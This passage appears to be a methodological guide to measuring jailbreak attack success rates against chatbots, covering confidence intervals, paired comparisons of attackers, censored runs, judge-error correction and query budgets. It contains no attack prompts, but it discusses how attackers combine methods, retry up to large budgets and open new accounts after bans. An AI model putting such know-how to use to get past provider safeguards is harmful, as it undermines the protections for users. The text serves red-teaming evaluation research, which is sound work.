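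Repeating an experiment on the same goals helps less than adding goals. In Miller's example, the chance of success varies evenly from 0 to 100% across questions. Running every question twice reduces the variance by a third, and no number of runs can reduce it by more than two-thirds. With 200 goals, a second run would reduce the margin of error from 6.9 points to 5.7, and no number of runs would reduce it below 4.0.

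The simple formula fails when the success rate is near 0% or 100%. If an attack succeeds on none of 50 goals, the formula gives an interval of 0% to 0%. The Wilson interval, which Pratap and colleagues use for this reason, runs from 0% to 7%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against the simple formula for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions, and finds that resampling also performs poorly on them. Miller is more comfortable with the simple formula, but is discussing tests with many questions. With 200 goals, resampling seems acceptable for the middle of the curve, while the Wilson interval is safer near the ends.

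### Comparing attackers on the same goals

At 100 calls, Mutator achieved 120 goals and Rewriter 136. The log also shows which ones:

| | Rewriter succeeded | Rewriter failed |
|---|---|---|
| Mutator succeeded | 108 | 12 |
| Mutator failed | 28 | 52 |

Both attackers faced the same 200 goals and had the same result on 160 of them, so only the other 40 affect the eight-point difference. If they had faced separate lists of 200 goals, the 95% interval for the difference would run from −1 to 17 points, and the tester couldn't rule out a tie.

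For a paired comparison, the tester scores each goal as 1 if only Rewriter succeeded, −1 if only Mutator did and 0 otherwise. The average is 0.08, or 8 points, with an interval from 2 to 14 points, so Rewriter's lead is probably real. Miller calls the gain in precision from pairing "free" because it takes no extra data. Even with pairing, fifty goals would have been too few, since the same proportions would give an interval of 12 points either way.

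Comparing more attackers raises the chance of finding a difference where none exists. Comparing every pair of the 11 attacks in *Fair ASR* would take 55 tests, and if all the attacks were equally good, about three tests would still find a difference at the usual 5% threshold. *evalci* corrects for this by requiring stronger evidence when there are more comparisons. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the paired method to several systems at once. Choosing the most favourable budget after seeing the curve also makes false differences more likely, so the tester should name the main budget in advance.

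### Goals that the attacker never achieves

Papers often describe an attack's efficiency by the median number of queries it needed when it succeeded. This flatters an attacker that fails on hard goals. Suppose both attackers try another ten goals, with at most 100 calls each:

| | Calls needed on successful goals | Failed goals | Median over successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutator | 2, 3, 5, 6 | 6 | 4 |
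| Rewriter | 2, 3, 5, 6, 20, 30, 40, 60, 80 | 1 | 20 |

Rewriter did as well as Mutator on the four easiest goals and also achieved five that Mutator couldn't. Those five extra successes are the only reason Rewriter's median is higher, which makes Mutator look five times as efficient.

Statisticians call the failed goals censored because the tester knows that each would take more than 100 calls, but not how many more. Medical researchers have the same problem when a study ends while some patients are still alive, and they solve it with a survival curve. Here the curve shows the share of goals the attacker has not yet achieved after k calls, or 1 − ASR@k. The median is the call at which the curve reaches 50%, which is call 20 for Rewriter. Mutator's curve never falls below 60%, so its median is "more than 100".

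He et al. instead count every failure at the full budget and report the average number of calls. The average is 61.6 for Mutator and 34.6 for Rewriter, which puts them in the right order. These are the calls an attacker would make before succeeding or giving up at 100, so the averages would change with a different limit. Talokar et al. add up the success rates at every budget. ASR@1 to ASR@100 add up to 38.8 for Mutator and 66.3 for Rewriter. Dividing by 100 gives the average height of the ASR-budget curve, 39% and 66%. A single number like this is useful when two attackers end at about the same rate, but it can hide curves that cross.

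Talokar and colleagues also matched the limits. Their attack could try up to ten strategies, while the rival method, X-Teaming, could try five, so they reported their result at five as well. On one target, the average score for completing the harmful task was 72.7 with ten strategies and 67.8 with five, compared with 27.0 for X-Teaming.

Survival curves can also use runs that stop early. Suppose a technical fault ends Rewriter's run after 25 calls on the goal where it would have succeeded at call 60. *Accurate Evaluation of Quickest Changepoint Detectors via Non-parametric Survival Analysis* (2026) explains why the two obvious shortcuts fail. Dropping the interrupted run discards 25 calls that are known to have failed, and would raise ASR@20 from 50% to 56%. Treating the run as a success at call 25 would make the target look weaker than it was.

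The Kaplan–Meier method keeps the goal in the count until call 25 and then removes it. At each later success, the surviving share shrinks by the fraction of remaining goals that succeeded:

0.5 × 3/4 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 0.125.

The estimated ASR@100 is therefore 87.5%, close to the 90% that the complete run would have shown. This estimate is reliable only if the reason for stopping is unrelated to the attack's chance of success. A random fault probably meets that condition, but a suspended account doesn't, because the provider may have suspended it for sending the messages that were least likely to work. If the threat model includes suspensions, the tester should count a goal interrupted by one as a failure.

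### Auditing the judge

The tester needs to know how often the judge misclassifies the responses each attacker elicits. For each attacker, people should label a random sample of both accepted and rejected responses, without knowing which attacker elicited them. If there are several targets, each combination of attacker and target needs its own sample.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to include the uncertainty from the labels when correcting a rate for the judge's errors. Suppose the judge marks a single response to each of 200 goals, and accepts 30%. In a labelled sample of 100 real successes and 100 failures, it accepts 90 of the successes and 10 of the failures. The corrected rate is (0.30 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10), or 25%. Its standard error is

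√[0.30 × 0.70 / 200 + 0.75² × 0.10 × 0.90 / 100 + 0.25² × 0.90 × 0.10 / 100] / (0.90 − 0.10),

or 5 percentage points. The three terms are the uncertainty from the goals, from the judge's false positives and from its missed successes. The 95% margin is about 10 points, compared with 6 for the uncorrected rate. The false-positive term is nine times as large as the one for missed successes, so any additional labels should go mostly to failed responses. Lee and colleagues recommend labelling a small pilot sample of each kind first, then deciding how to divide the rest.

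Labelling is expensive, so a tester may want to measure the judge's errors once and apply the same correction to every attacker. Lee and colleagues show that this works even if the attackers have very different success rates, provided the judge's two error rates are the same for each attacker. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how wrong the corrected success rates can be when the judge's error rates differ.

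For example, suppose Mutator's true rate is 30% and Rewriter's is 25%. The judge accepts 90% of real successes from both, but wrongly accepts 5% of Mutator's failures and 20% of Rewriter's. The measured rates are then 30.5% and 37.5%, which puts Rewriter ahead by 7 points. Correcting both measured rates with Mutator's error rates gives 30% and 38%, which increases the false lead to 8 points. Recovering the true order requires correcting each attacker's rate with its own error rates.

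Fiedler found such a reversal in real data, when language models judged two other models' answers to biology questions. One judge's true positive rate exceeded its false positive rate by 38 percentage points on one model's answers but by only 9 on the other's. The correction divides by this difference, so a small difference magnifies every mistake. When the difference is close to zero, the judge can barely tell successes from failures, and the tester needs a better judge.

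The formula applies to single responses. For ASR@100, people can check the judge more directly by reading the first accepted response for each of the 296 goals it marked as achieved across Mutator, Rewriter and the plain requests. If a person rejects that response, they read the next accepted one in the log, or the attack resumes if it had stopped. The tester still needs a sample of responses the judge rejected to estimate how many successes it missed.

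### Two sets of published advice

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, wrote the best-known checklist for testing defences. They wrote it for image classifiers, where the "budget" is usually how much an attacker may change the picture. Several items carry over directly:

- State the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and assume the attacker knows how the defence works.
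- Attack the complete system, with an attack adapted to it.
- Plot success against the budget.
- Double the number of steps and check that success doesn't rise.
- Try a simple random search. If it succeeds where a sophisticated attack fails, the sophisticated attack needs work.
- Combine attacks goal by goal.

The last item can change the answer. Mutator achieved 60% of the 200 goals and Rewriter 68%, but together they achieved 148 different goals, or 74%. For a developer who wants to know how exposed the chatbot is, 74% is the more useful figure, though an attacker using both methods could need 200 calls.

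Other items need changing for language models. Carlini and colleagues recommend extending the curve until every attack succeeds, because an attacker who may change a picture without limit can always replace it with a different one. A chatbot may never fulfil some goals at any budget, so a curve that levels off below 100% doesn't prove that the attack is faulty. Carlini and colleagues also write that few realistic attackers could compute 100 steps but not 1,000. That is true when attackers run the calculations on their own computers, but a provider can easily stop someone after 100 messages. If doubling the budget from 100 to 200 raises the rate, the result at 100 is still valid for an attacker who has to stop there, but it doesn't show the most the attack can achieve.

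Chouldechova and colleagues recommend defining what the rate measures, choosing estimands worth comparing, checking that the goals break the stated rules, and reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each target and attack. Carlini and colleagues had little need for the last two, because a classifier's answer either matches the correct label or doesn't.

The two papers also have different aims. Carlini and colleagues want to find the strongest attack on one defence, so they encourage testers to change the attack for each defence. Chouldechova and colleagues want two success rates to mean the same thing. A comparison of attackers needs both sets of advice, because the advice from Chouldechova and colleagues wouldn't reveal that an attack failed because of a bug, and a tester could follow much of Carlini and colleagues' 2019 checklist and still compare a success rate from one attempt with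 a rate from 392. Carlini and colleagues warn against following their checklist blindly, since some useless defences would pass every item and some of the strongest defences known at the time would fail at least one.

### Cost, closed systems and missing logs

The protocol needs up to 60,000 target calls for two attackers and a baseline, with 200 goals and 100 calls per goal. Two more complete runs of Rewriter bring the total to 100,000. Stopping at the first success greatly reduces the number of calls. In He and colleagues' HarmBench runs, TAP and Best-of-N stopped after an average of 40 and 43 calls out of a possible 100. The tester still gets every point on the curve, but doesn't learn how many of the remaining attempts would have worked, and so loses the more precise estimate for Mutator.

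If there isn't enough money for the full test, it is usually better to lower the maximum query budget than to drop goals. With 4,000 calls per attacker, a tester could make 20 attempts at each of 200 goals, with a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, or 100 attempts at each of 40 goals, with a margin of about 15. The first option supports a narrower claim, about attackers with 20 calls, but the estimate is much more precise.

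The tester of a closed system may not know which filters are running or when they change. The result therefore describes the service on the test dates, which the report should give.

A tester who opens a new account after each ban is measuring an attacker who can do the same, and may be breaking the provider's rules. Getting the provider's permission avoids breaking the rules, but a research account may have weaker filters than an ordinary one. The best compromise is probably to test with permission, keep the ordinary filters on, and record which calls would have led to a warning or suspension. Readers can then see the success-rate curve for an attacker who has to stop after the first, fifth or tenth such call.

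Chouldechova and colleagues found that published papers frequently define ASR ambiguously and leave its calculation out of the released code. Most of these problems can't be fixed afterwards without detailed logs, and they had to run new experiments for their own case study. Researchers may hesitate to publish logs full of working attacks, but a table with only the goal number, attempt number and verdict would let others redraw the curve without revealing any attack text.

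### Reading a paper that gives only one number

Even without a log, a reader can use a paper's one-shot rate r to set limits on ASR@k. If attempts are independent and each goal has a fixed chance of success, ASR@k lies between r and 1 − (1 − r)ᵏ. The lower limit applies if every goal either always succeeds or never does, and the upper limit applies if all goals are equally hard. For example, a one-shot rate of 5% gives an ASR@10 between 5% and 40%. An attacker that learns from earlier attempts can exceed the upper limit.

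The average success rate of single attempts must be at least ASR@k divided by k. Generation Exploitation's 89% over 392 responses could therefore come from a per-response rate as low as 0.2%. GCG's one-shot rate of 31% is compatible with an ASR@392 anywhere from 31% to nearly 100%. Because 89% falls inside that range, we can't tell from the two published numbers which attack is better.

Results at unequal budgets are sometimes enough to rank two attackers. ASR@k can't fall as k rises, so if the attacker with fewer attempts has the higher rate, it must also lead at every budget between the two. In He and colleagues' tests on HarmBench, the eight CodeAttack templates averaged 90.7% over five models, and Best-of-N averaged 81.3% with 100 calls. So CodeAttack was ahead on average at every budget from eight to 100 calls, according to the judge used in those tests.

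Readers can estimate a rough margin of error from the number of goals, and the judge's name gives them some idea of whether the success rate is likely to be too high or too low. If the paper doesn't report the number of attempts, they can't use the rate to rank the attack against another.
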